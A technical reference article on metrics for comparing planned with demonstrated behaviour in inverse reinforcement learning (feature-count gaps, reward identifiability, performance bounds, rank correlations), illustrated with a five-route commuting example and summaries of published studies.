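# Metrics for comparing planned behaviour with demonstrated behaviour

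## Planners, demonstrations and learned objectives

Metrics for comparing planned behaviour with demonstrated behaviour measure how closely the output of a planning program or learned controller matches examples from a person or another expert. Researchers use them on route planners, self-driving cars and robots. The feature-count gap compares totals, such as the minutes and turns in two routes. Rank correlations compare how two objectives order the same alternatives. Other metrics measure the overlap between two routes or two sequences of actions.

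Demonstrations matter because people can often do a task well without being able to write down their objectives. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) give the example of highway driving. A driver trades off speed, following distance, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng did not believe they could assign the right weight to each of these. Showing a machine how to drive is easier, but somebody then has to check what it learned.

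### The basic terms

A *trajectory* lists, in order, the states that a system passes through and the actions it takes along the way:

$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, \dots, s_{T-1}, a_{T-1}, s_T)$$

For a car in a city, the state can be the road segment it is on, and the action its choice at the next junction. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) modelled the roads around Pittsburgh this way, with over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 moves at junctions as actions. They fitted the model to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers. Each recorded trip was a *demonstration*, a trajectory from the person or expert whose behaviour is the standard. A set of $N$ demonstrations is $\mathcal{D} = \{\tau_1, \dots, \tau_N\}$.

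A *policy*, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in every state. A trajectory from one trip records only what the driver did at the junctions along the way, while a policy also covers the junctions the driver never reached.

A *reward function* scores each step, and cost is simply negative reward. Much of the work on learning from demonstrations assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, meaning measurable properties of a step:

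$$R(s,a) = w_1\phi_1(s,a) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s,a)$$

The $\phi_i$ are the features, and the weights $w_i$ set how much each one contributes to the reward. Adding up the rewards of the steps gives the reward of a whole trajectory, $R(\tau) = w \cdot f(\tau)$, where $f(\tau)$ lists the *feature counts*, such as total minutes and total turns. Ziebart and colleagues used 22 such counts, including the miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. Linearity is a strong assumption because it gives two routes with the same counts the same reward, whatever order things happen in.

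A *planner* is a program that searches for the trajectory or policy with the highest reward under a given objective:

$$\tau^* = \arg\max_{\tau} R(\tau)$$

When chance affects the outcome (for example, through traffic or a slipping wheel), the planner maximises the expected total reward instead, often with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* runs this problem backwards. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well. The inverse problem starts from the behaviour and asks for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave three algorithms for it in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In the simplest version, the task is to find weights under which the demonstration $\tau_D$ does at least as well as every alternative:

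$$w \cdot f(\tau_D) \ge w \cdot f(\tau) \quad \text{for every available } \tau$$

The reward function that comes out is the *learned objective*.

A system can also copy the expert's actions directly, without learning an objective, which is called behaviour cloning. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, compare the two approaches using the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly. Cloning might teach it to turn right at a particular intersection, which doesn't help at intersections the expert never visited. A robot that has inferred a preference for fast roads with few stop signs can plan a route from anywhere. This is the usual argument for learning an objective, and it depends on the inferred preference being correct.

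### Five routes to work

Suppose a driver can take any of five routes and wants to minimise minutes plus turns, so the driver takes route A. Two learned objectives are proposed to explain this choice. Learned objective 1 is to minimise minutes only, and learned objective 2 is to minimise one tenth of the minutes plus the turns.

| Route | Minutes | Turns | True cost | Learned objective 1 | Learned objective 2 |
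|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 12 | 10 | 3.0 |
| B | 9 | 5 | 14 | 9 | 5.9 |
| C | 12 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 5.2 |
| D | 14 | 4 | 18 | 14 | 5.4 |
| E | 16 | 6 | 22 | 16 | 7.6 |

With learned objective 1, a planner picks B, which is a minute faster than A but has three more turns. With learned objective 2, it picks A, as the driver did.

The true-cost column exists only because the example stipulates it. For a real driver, we would know only that the driver took A and how many minutes and turns each route has. We would have to infer everything else, including the true costs.

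### Three questions behind one score

People who report a high agreement score may have any of these questions in mind:

- Does the system act like the demonstrator?
- Does it pursue the same objective?
- Will it do well in new situations?

The answers can differ even with only five routes. Learned objective 2 reproduces the driver's choice exactly, yet it counts a turn as equivalent to ten minutes of driving, while the driver counts it as one. If roadworks close route A, the driver's best remaining option is B, at a true cost of 14. A planner with learned objective 2 chooses C instead, because it scores C at 5.2 and B at 5.9, and lower is better. A planner with learned objective 1, which got the original choice wrong, now correctly chooses B. This is partly luck, since an objective that ignores turns will choose badly on some other set of streets. But a score computed only on the original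 choice would have favoured learned objective 2, which fails once the road closes.

It is sometimes enough for a planner to act like the demonstrator without sharing the demonstrator's objective. Abbeel and Ng proved that their algorithm finds a policy that performs about as well as the expert, measured by the expert's unknown reward, and they noted that it need not recover that reward. The guarantee depends on matching the expert's feature counts. This may be all that matters to someone who wants a car driven well on the roads where the demonstrations took place.

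Measuring whether the objective itself is right is harder, as Arora and Doshi (2018) explain in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Comparing the learned reward function with the true one number by number is misleading, because doubling every reward leaves behaviour unchanged, while two reward functions that differ in only a few places can lead to very different behaviour. Comparing policies state by state is also unreliable, because one wrong action in a critical state can ruin the task and barely change the score. Arora and Doshi therefore prefer to compare how much true reward the two policies earn, a loss closely related to what other authors call regret. Researchers can use this measure in experiments where they wrote the reward themselves, but not with a demonstrator such as a taxi driver, whose true reward is unknown.

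### Why behaviour leaves the objective open

Inferring objectives has a more fundamental difficulty than a shortage of data. If every weight is zero, every route scores zero, so A is optimal along with the rest. Ziebart and colleagues point to this all-zero solution, which satisfies the inequality that defines the inverse problem. Similarly, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) note in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that a reward with the same value everywhere makes all behaviour optimal in the endless, discounted tasks they study.

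Even without such degenerate cases, many objectives fit the driver's choice. In the route example, the driver rejected B, which would have saved one minute but added three turns, so avoiding a turn must be worth at least 20 seconds to this driver. The other three routes are slower than A and have more turns, so anyone who dislikes both would reject them regardless of the exchange rate. Any rate of at least 20 seconds per turn therefore fits the choice, including the true rate of one minute and learned objective 2's rate of ten minutes. A driver who mildly enjoys spending time driving could also have chosen A. Observing the same choice repeatedly would not narrow the range.

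The rewards that fit the demonstrations form the *feasible set*. Some differences between them are harmless. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant never changes which behaviour is best. Neither does potential shaping, which assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Each step cancels what the previous step added for arriving, so over a complete trip the additions sum to an amount that depends on the starting point and not on the route. Gleave and Toyer (2022) note in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that such differences can be ignored, but that many others change the best policy, perhaps only in states that no demonstration visited.

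Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions cannot be distinguished using each kind of data, even with unlimited data, and compared this ambiguity with what each use of the reward can tolerate. Most kinds of data are good enough for computing an optimal policy in the same environment, because every reward function that still fits the data leads to a policy that is optimal under the true one.

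A change of environment removes that protection. Suppose a motorway exit leads to a clear road nine times in ten and to a jam otherwise. One reward function subtracts 1 for taking the exit, whichever road follows. Another subtracts nothing for the clear road and 10 for the jam. Both penalties average 1, so no demonstration in this city can distinguish the two functions. If the jam becomes as likely as the clear road, the first penalty stays at 1 and the second rises to an average of 5. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that wherever the new environment responds to actions differently from the old one, the old data place essentially no constraint on which actions the learned reward favours. The result depends on letting the reward vary with where an action leads, and it is weaker for simpler reward functions such as the minutes and turns above.

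Imperfect demonstrators can reveal more about the true cost than perfect ones. In the model of Ziebart and colleagues, the probability of a route falls exponentially with its cost. Under the true cost, B is 2 worse than A, so the driver should take A about 7 times as often as B. Under learned objective 2, the difference is 2.9, so the ratio should be about 18. An evaluator could distinguish the two from a long enough log of trips, but not if the driver always took A. This only works if people err in the way the model assumes, and Skalse and colleagues caution that human demonstrations rarely fit such models exactly.

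Even when the expert's policy is fully known, many rewards are compatible with it, and these form the feasible set. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) stress that these rewards lead to different behaviour in a new environment, and they sort existing methods by how they handle this. Many methods use whichever compatible reward the algorithm happens to find, with no guarantee that it is the true one. A more cautious method chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case loss across the set. Lazzati and Metelli prefer an average over the set, which avoids both extremes but requires an assumption about which rewards are likely.

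### Watching the demonstrator somewhere else

The better remedy is to observe the driver in a different situation. With route A closed, the driver chooses B over C, accepting one extra turn to save three minutes, so avoiding a turn is worth at most three minutes to the driver. Together with the first observation, this puts the exchange rate between 20 seconds and three minutes per turn, which rules out learned objective 2, whose rate is ten minutes.

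*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies experts who partly randomise their actions. It shows that demonstrations in a single environment leave the reward ambiguous, and that demonstrations of the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, resolve this ambiguity.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence of how much this matters in practice, in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They built sets of ten small artificial environments that shared one reward but differed in where actions lead. They gave each learning method 100 demonstrations, tested it in 1,000 environments it had not seen, and measured its worst shortfall from the best achievable score. When the training environments all differed strongly from one another, a reward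 learned from only one of them fell short by 0.18, compared with 0.03 for a reward learned from all ten in rotation. When the training environments were all equivalent, every method did about equally well on them.

Plain behaviour cloning from a single environment fell short by 0.15, slightly less than the reward learned from a single environment. In this test, inferring an objective had no advantage over copying behaviour until the demonstrations came from more than one environment, which counts against the usual argument for learning objectives. However, the reward was hard to learn in these environments because it had separate weights for individual states and actions, so evidence about one weight was little help in estimating the others. Two weights shared by every street in a city are much easier to estimate.

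Villin and colleagues also let the algorithm choose where to watch the expert next. In a set of 100 random mazes, choosing the most informative maze each time did as well with 20 demonstrations as rotating through the mazes did with 100. The algorithm often chose mazes with no solution. An expert who cannot reach any goal wanders at random, which, unlike a successful run, shows that no ordinary square is worth more than another.

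Demonstrations from different people in the same environment can also help. Kim and colleagues take several imperfect demonstrators, work out which rewards are compatible with each one, and keep only those compatible with all of them. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it. Under some conditions, the method recovers the rewards that make the best policy optimal, even though nobody demonstrated that policy. However, someone must state beforehand how far from optimal each demonstrator might be.

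## Comparing feature counts

A feature-count comparison subtracts the demonstrator's feature totals from the planner's. When a planner with learned objective 1 picks route B instead of the driver's route A, the difference is one less minute and three more turns. This calculation doesn't require knowing the driver's true objective, so the method also works for real drivers.

### Computing the gap

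1. Choose the features $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_k$, such as the minutes spent on a road segment and whether the car turned at the end of it.
2. Add up each feature along each demonstration: $f(\tau_i) = \sum_t \phi(s_t, a_t)$.
3. Average over the $N$ demonstrations: $\hat\mu_E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i f(\tau_i)$.
4. Compute the planner's expected counts: $\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \phi(s_t, a_t)\right]$.
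5. Subtract: $\Delta = \mu(\pi) - \hat\mu_E$.
6. Choose units for the features and a norm, which is a rule for turning the list of differences into one number.

Step 4 usually takes the most work. If the planner returns a single route and nothing is random, the evaluator just counts along that route. Otherwise there are two options. One is to run the policy many times and average the results. The other is to track $D_t(s)$, the probability of being in state $s$ at step $t$:

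$$D_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} D_t(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s, a)$$

Here $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. The expected counts are the features of each state and action multiplied by $D_t(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)$, summed over all states, actions and steps.

These counts are *undiscounted*, which suits tasks that end, like the taxi trips of Ziebart and colleagues. In a task that never ends, the totals could grow forever, so Abbeel and Ng applied the discount factor $\gamma$:

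$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

They called these *discounted* counts feature expectations, and Gammelli and colleagues still use that name. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the inverse problem as a search for weights whose best policy has the same discounted counts as the demonstrator.

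If a feature lies between 0 and 1 at each step, its discounted count cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$. Abbeel and Ng note that cutting the sum off after $\log_\gamma(\epsilon(1-\gamma))$ steps changes the count by at most $\epsilon$. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 44 steps.

Discounting shrinks the gaps between routes. If each minute of driving is one step and $\gamma = 0.9$, A's ten minutes become a count of 6.51, B's nine become 6.13 and C's twelve become 7.18. B's one-minute saving shrinks to 0.39 and C's two-minute delay to 0.66, because the extra minutes come at the end of the trip, where steps are discounted most. The evaluator therefore has to use the same discount for the planned and demonstrated counts. The rest of the route example uses undiscounted counts.

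Abbeel and Ng compared feature counts in a driving simulator, where there was no true reward to check against. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and their algorithm learned a policy for each. In the "nasty" style, which meant hitting as many cars as possible, the demonstrator's collision count was 0.117 and the learned policy's was 0.133. Lane use matched less well, with the demonstrator spending 47% of the time in the middle lane and the learned policy 32%. Abbeel and Ng judged that the learned policies had captured all five styles. Whether the 15-percentage-point difference in lane use matters depends on how much the driver cares about lanes, which feature counts don't measure.

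### What a small gap guarantees

If the reward is linear in the features, a small gap does limit how much reward the planner can lose. The planner's expected total reward is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$ and the demonstrator's is $w \cdot \mu_E$, so the two differ by $w \cdot \Delta$. No term in that sum can exceed the largest weight times the size of that feature's gap:

$$\left| w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E \right| = \left| \sum_i w_i \Delta_i \right| \le \max_i |w_i| \; \sum_i |\Delta_i|$$

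The difference in value is therefore at most the largest weight times the summed absolute gap, which is the form used in lecture slides from McGill University (2024). The original proof by Abbeel and Ng instead assumes that the absolute weights sum to at most 1, and bounds the difference by the Euclidean length of the gap. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) tightens this bound to the largest gap in any single feature. It makes the same assumption about the weights, so the worst possible reward function puts all its weight on that feature. For all three bounds, the evaluator needs a limit on the size of the weights but not the weights themselves.

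In the route example, a minute and a turn each cost 1, so the largest weight is 1 and the bound equals the summed gap. The true loss is the extra cost compared with route A.

| Route | Gap from A (minutes, turns) | Bound | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | (−1, +3) | 4 | 2 |
| C | (+2, +2) | 4 | 4 |
| D | (+4, +2) | 6 | 6 |
| E | (+6, +4) | 10 | 10 |

B and C have the same bound, although the driver loses twice as much with C. This is because the absolute values count the minute that B saves as a minute lost, which would be right only for a driver who enjoys driving time as much as they dislike turns. If the evaluator knows that the driver dislikes both, and that neither weight exceeds 1, the most the driver can lose with B is 3, which happens if they care only about turns. With C they can still lose 4. Knowing the signs of the weights is therefore enough to rank B above C.

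*Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2024) uses the worst case for training. Among reward functions of a given size, the one that most favours the demonstrator over the current policy points in the same direction as the gap. For a planner that picks B, this reward adds 1 for each minute of driving and subtracts 3 for each turn. The algorithm improves the policy under that reward, recomputes the gap and repeats. On ten simulated control tasks with a single demonstration each, it beat competing methods by 16% on average return. Reducing the gap directly can therefore produce capable policies, at least with the features used in those tests, which the algorithm learned from data.

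### Units decide the verdict

Adding minutes to turns makes sense in the example only because the driver weighs a minute and a turn equally. A more common norm is the Euclidean length of the gap, $\sqrt{\sum_i \Delta_i^2}$, which depends heavily on the units.

| | Route B | Route C | Closer to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in minutes | 3.16 | 2.83 | C |
| Time in seconds | 60.07 | 120.02 | B |

Measuring time in seconds instead of minutes doesn't change the routes, but the time gaps become −60 and +120 and far outweigh the gaps in turns. The result of the comparison reverses once the unit of time drops below about 46 seconds. The true loss doesn't depend on the unit, because the weight per unit shrinks as the number of units grows, so a second has a sixtieth of the weight of a minute.

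Multiplying each gap by its weight before combining the gaps removes the units, but an evaluator who knew the weights could compute the true loss directly.

Another common fix is to divide each feature by its range. Across the five routes, the range is 7 minutes for time and 4 for turns. The Euclidean gaps become 0.76 for B and 0.58 for C, so C looks closer. But adding a route that nobody would take can change this result. A sixth route with 12 minutes and 12 turns raises the range of turns to 10. The gaps become 0.33 for B and 0.35 for C, so B looks closer.

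The same problem comes up when researchers match features of text. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, fine-tune language models so that the average features of their output match those of reference text. The features are internal activations in a frozen copy of the model, and some of them can dominate the total. The paper's remedy is *whitening*, a transformation that removes correlations between features and puts them on a common scale, based on how they vary across the model's own samples. For routes, whitening would make the gap the same whether time is recorded in minutes or seconds. But a feature that rarely varies would get a large multiplier whether it records collisions or the colour of the road signs, so the whitened gap would measure how unusual a difference is, which may have little to do with how much the driver minds it.

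With only a few features, it is better to report each gap in its own units before calculating any norm. For example, "one minute less, three turns more" is more useful than the Euclidean norm of those gaps, 3.16.

### How many demonstrations are enough

The demonstrator's average counts are only an estimate. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of $N$ independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to be from the true mean. Applied to $k$ features at once, it gives

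$$P(\text{some average is off by more than } \tau) \le 2k\,e^{-2\tau^2 N}$$

Setting the right-hand side to $\delta$ and solving for $N$ gives the number of demonstrations needed:

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2\tau^2}$$

For two features with totals scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence require $\ln(80)/0.02$, or about 220 demonstrations. The 22 features in the taxi model would need only 339. Halving the error to 0.05 has a larger effect, raising the requirement for two features to 877.

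An error of 0.1 may also be too coarse. If trips can take up to 20 minutes and have up to 10 turns, it corresponds to two minutes or one turn, so B's saving of one minute would be smaller than the error.

Guaranteeing the total reward takes far more data. Abbeel and Ng's theorem gives a guarantee with $\frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$ demonstrations. With two features, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a permitted loss of 0.1, this is about 175,000. These formulas allow for the most variable demonstrator possible, so they are very pessimistic. In Abbeel and Ng's own tests on a 128-by-128 grid, a few demonstrations were enough to get close to the expert's performance.

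With few demonstrations, even a perfect policy will show a gap. Suppose the driver alternates between A and D, so that the true average is 12 minutes and 3 turns. A policy that reproduces this habit exactly has the same average. But if the evaluator has recorded only one trip, the policy's average will differ from it by two minutes and one turn, whichever route the driver took, giving a squared Euclidean gap of 5. Jelassi and colleagues face the same issue when they compare a model's average features with a single reference text. They show that a perfect model would still score the variance of the reference features, so a model's score should be compared with that variance.

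### A small gap on the training data

Some methods push the gap to zero as part of training. The maximum-entropy model of Ziebart and colleagues gives each route the probability

$$P(\tau \mid w) = \frac{e^{w \cdot f(\tau)}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\tau'} e^{w \cdot f(\tau')}$$

Training looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The average log-probability of the demonstrations is $L(w) = w \cdot \hat\mu_E - \ln Z(w)$. Differentiating $\ln Z(w)$ gives the model's own expected counts, so

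$$\nabla L(w) = \hat\mu_E - \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid w)\, f(\tau) = -\Delta$$

The training gradient is the feature-count gap with its sign reversed, so training has converged when the gap is zero. A small gap on the training data therefore shows only that the fitting worked. To learn more, the evaluator needs trips not used for fitting. Ziebart and colleagues trained on 20% of their usable taxi trips and tested on the other 80%.

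The same gradient appears in other derivations. Gleave and Toyer start by looking for the most random policy whose feature counts match the demonstrator's, and the reward weights are the penalties that enforce the match. Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021) proved in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* that, for linear rewards, this method is equivalent to one the economist John Rust developed in the 1980s, which attributes apparently poor choices to influences the researcher cannot see. A zero gap on the training data is just as uninformative for Rust's method.

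Closing the gap in feature counts can make the learned objective worse. For the driver who always chooses A, a model with the true weights predicts A on 86% of trips, B on 12% and C on nearly 2%, which averages 9.92 minutes and 2.39 turns. The driver's actual counts are 10 and 2. The true weights leave this gap because the model assumes that people make mistakes, and this driver never does. If the fit starts from the true weights, the first training step lowers the penalty on minutes and raises the penalty on turns. With further small steps, the gap shrinks towards zero, but the weights grow without limit and the exchange rate drifts from the correct one minute per turn towards three.

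A large gap does not necessarily mean poor performance. Jelassi and colleagues trained a small language model to write code, rewarding programs that passed automatic checks. Its accuracy on a standard set of programming problems rose, but the features of its output moved further from those of the reference solutions, because a program can be correct without resembling the reference. Training the model to reduce the feature gap instead gave similar accuracy and a much smaller gap, so the two goals are compatible. But a user who only wants working code has little reason to care about the gap.

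### Differences that the counts miss

A route F that also took 10 minutes and had 2 turns, but shared no street with A, would have a gap of zero. If the driver cares only about minutes and turns, F is as good as A. An evaluator who wants to know which streets the driver will use needs a different metric.

Averaging feature counts over trips hides further differences. The driver who alternates between A and D averages 12 minutes and 3 turns. A planner that always takes another route with exactly those counts matches perfectly, even though the driver has never used that route. The average cost also matches, since the driver's trips cost 12 and 18 and the planner's always cost 15. But if the driver has to arrive within 13 minutes, the planner is always on time and the driver is late on every other trip. The guarantee does not cover this case because whether a trip meets a deadline is not a linear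 function of minutes.

Feature counts can also match when the driver is steady and the planner is erratic. If the driver always takes C, a planner that takes A on five trips out of eleven, B on two and E on four has the same average of 12 minutes and 4 turns without ever taking C. Abbeel and Ng use such mixtures deliberately. When no single policy found by their algorithm matches the expert, they choose among the policies at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that make the averages match. Ziebart and colleagues object that many different mixtures can match the same counts. Their maximum-entropy rule picks the single distribution that adds no preferences beyond those needed for the match, but this does not show that the driver behaves that way.

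Counts also lose the order of events. A parent who drops a child at school and then drives to work may have the same minutes, turns and school visits as one who goes to the office first. Discounting makes timing matter, but only by giving less weight to later events. To capture the order, someone has to define a feature for it, such as arriving at the office with the child still in the car.

The hardest problem is a relevant feature that nobody included. If the driver prefers A because it avoids a toll, for example, a planner could match the minutes and turns and still pay the toll every day. Abbeel and Ng showed that small omissions have a limited effect. If the true reward differs from a linear function of the included features by at most $e$ at each step, the planner's and driver's discounted totals each change by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$, and the difference between them changes by at most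 twice that. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the difference can change by up to $20e$, so the bound is useful only if $e$ is small.

Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how much the choice of features can matter. One of their tasks is balancing a pole on a moving cart, with a maximum score of 500. They recorded 200 runs by an expert controller, learned rewards from different sets of features, and trained a policy on each reward.

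| Features | Average score |
|---|---|
| State variables such as position and angle | 8.4 |
| Chosen by hand | 92.9 |
| State variables with all squares and products | 114.7 |
| Automatic selection from that full set | 454.9 |

State variables alone are a poor choice because a pole that swings equally far left and right has the same average angle as one that stands still. Adding their squares and products fixes this, and the paper proves that matching these features means matching the mean and covariance of the states. Distributions with the same mean and covariance can still differ, for example in how often the pole comes close to falling. Missing features don't fully explain the low scores, however, because the full set contained everything in the selected subset and still did badly. The paper attributes this to noise and spurious correlations.

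Jain and colleagues admit that nobody can generally ensure that the features cover the expert's reward without inside information, so they learn features that distinguish many kinds of behaviour. Jelassi and colleagues use thousands of internal activations and hope that these are nearly rich enough for matching averages to imply matching distributions. Richer features reveal more differences but make the gap harder to interpret, since few people can say whether a difference in a given activation matters.

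Even with perfect features, matching feature counts cannot recover a preference that the expert's demonstrations don't show. An objective that rewards only route A leaves a gap of zero in every possible feature, yet it treats B and E as equally good. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (Castro, Li and Zhang, 2019) proves that such cases exist and constructs one on a 16-by-16 grid, where even rows are better than odd ones but the optimal policy doesn't show it. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm missed this preference even with a separate feature for every square. Castro and colleagues recovered it by adding worse demonstrators, ranked by quality, and their policies performed at least 20% better. Because their method had more data, this is evidence for showing bad routes as well as good ones, not for a better way of matching counts.

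### When the largest gap is the wrong one

Brown and Niekum tested whether a bound based on feature counts could rank policies correctly. They recorded one 100-step demonstration on a simulated motorway, in which the car changed lanes at random but never hit anything or left the road. They then scored three policies with two bounds, for which lower values are better. One was the largest gap between the policy's discounted feature counts and the demonstrator's, and the other was a Bayesian bound.

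| Policy | Collisions | Feature-count bound | Bayesian bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids collisions, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Ignores other cars, changes lanes at random | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The feature-count bound ranks the only safe policy last. The car is in a lane at every step but collides only occasionally, so differences in lane use produce the biggest gaps in feature counts. The safe policy prefers the right lane, while the demonstrator used all three. The policy that ignores other cars also drifts between lanes, so its counts look similar to the demonstrator's.

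The Bayesian bound uses the demonstrator's individual decisions. Brown and Niekum sample many reward functions, favouring those that explain the demonstrated actions well. For each one, they compute how much reward the policy loses compared with the best policy for that reward function. The bound is roughly the 95th percentile of those losses, with an allowance for sampling error. A driver who keeps dodging cars probably cares about collisions, so few of the sampled reward functions ignore them.

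The route example shows the difference. Following Brown and Niekum, suppose the two costs add up to 1, with a share $b$ on turns. Route C then loses 2 whatever $b$ is, and route B loses $4b - 1$. The largest gap in feature counts from A is 3 for B and 2 for C, so the feature-count bound favours C. The driver's choice of A over B implies that $b$ is at least 1/4. If every value from there to 1 is equally likely, the 95th percentile of B's loss is 2.85, and C still looks safer. Then roadworks close A, and the driver chooses B over C, which implies that $b$ is at most 3/4. The 95th percentile of B's loss falls to 1.9, and B now looks safer. This ranking is correct, because the true value of $b$ is 1/2, where B loses 1 and C loses 2. The feature-count bound does not change after the roadworks, because the gap between each route and A stays the same.

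Brown and Niekum also compared how much data the bounds need, on 200 random grids. With one demonstration, the Bayesian bound was within 0.94 of the true loss on average, and it was a valid upper limit 98% of the time. A Hoeffding-style formula would need 23,146 demonstrations to come as close. The Bayesian bound needs fewer because it relies on a model of how the demonstrator chooses actions, and that model can be wrong. When the demonstrator acted at random a fifth of the time and the model was set for much more reliable behaviour, the Bayesian bound often fell below the true loss.

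### When the counts themselves are wrong

Everything so far assumes that the evaluator has computed the planner's counts correctly. However, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) proved in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the best-known maximum-entropy algorithm, which Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008 and revised in 2010, can compute the wrong expected counts in both versions. Many online implementations followed these versions.

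The proof uses a world in which each state is equally likely to come next, regardless of the action. Suppose there are two squares, with rewards of 1 and 0. The model weights each trajectory by the exponential of its reward, so trajectories that land on the good square more often become more probable. The good square should therefore get $e/(1+e)$ of the visits, or 73%. The published algorithms give it 50%, whatever the rewards are, so they do not follow the gradient of the likelihood they are supposed to maximise.

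A real traveller in that world would experience 50%. The model gives 73% because it treats good luck as if the traveller had chosen it. Gleave and Toyer warn that the original model therefore favours risky actions when outcomes are uncertain. They recommend *causal entropy*, which measures only the randomness in the policy's own choices. The two versions of the model are the same when the environment has no randomness.

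Snoswell and colleagues then wrote an algorithm that computes the model's counts exactly and compared it with the published algorithms on FrozenLake. In this standard test, a traveller crosses a 4-by-4 grid of slippery ice with holes. In each of 50 repetitions, every algorithm learned a reward from 50 demonstrations. Value loss here is the true value lost by following the learned reward, summed over all 16 squares.

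| Algorithm | Value loss | Log-likelihood of the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 55.2 | −133 |
| 2008 version | 634.0 | −336 |
| 2010 version | 596.7 | −365 |

The exact algorithm is far better on both measures. The ranking of the two older versions depends on the measure, but their likelihoods are too close, given the variation between repeats, to say which is worse.

Even the exact algorithm did not reach zero loss on this task, however many demonstrations it had. The expert slipped into a hole in about 18% of runs, and the loss disappeared only when those runs were removed from the data. This fits the warning from Gleave and Toyer, since a model that treats chance outcomes as choices will interpret a slip as partly intended.

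FrozenLake is tiny and unusually random, so the errors may be smaller elsewhere, though the exact algorithm also did better on taxi trips in Porto. Researchers who report a feature-count gap can guard against this kind of mistake by running the finished policy and counting the features it encounters. Training stops when the program's own counts match the demonstrator's, even if it computed them incorrectly, so the gap it reports is not an independent check.

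## Computing a rank correlation

A rank correlation measures how well two orderings of the same items agree. In the route example, an evaluator ranks the five routes from best to worst under the driver's objective and again under the learned objective, then calculates the correlation between the two rankings. The result is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

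The feature-count gap needed only the demonstrated route, but a rank correlation needs an order for the whole *candidate set*, meaning all the items in the ranking. The driver never ranked the routes. Taking route A shows that the driver preferred it to the other four, but not whether the driver would rather take B or E. Most of the order therefore has to come from somewhere other than the demonstration.

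### Where a ranking can come from

Demonstrations of different quality are one source of rankings. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, let the demonstrator rank trajectories in any way, such as by comparing pairs or rating each on a scale. In their tests on three simulated walking robots, they saved a controller at regular points during its training and recorded a run from each saved version. They then ranked the runs by true reward, without human judges.

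Rankings can also be generated automatically. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) copies the demonstrator by behaviour cloning, adds increasing random noise to the copy, and ranks noisier runs as worse. This assumption is reasonable for a competent driver, since random turns rarely improve a trip, but riskier for a demonstrator who is barely better than random.

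People can also rank behaviour after watching it. *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) uses recordings in which several robot policies attempted the same task and a human evaluator scored each attempt, for example 0 for failure and 100 for success. Sorting the attempts by score gives a human ranking to compare with a reward model's. The trajectory alignment coefficient applies Kendall's tau-b to human rankings of this kind.

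An evaluator with a long enough log of trips can rank routes by how often the driver takes them. If the driver makes mistakes as Ziebart and colleagues assume, 1,000 trips would probably give the correct order, but 100 would probably leave D and E tied at zero. If the driver never makes mistakes, every route except A will be tied at zero, however long the log. Frequencies also depend on more than preference, since the driver may never have heard of route C.

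Another option is to rank problems instead of solutions. For example, we can rank puzzles by how often people fail them and by how difficult they are for a planner, then compare the two rankings.

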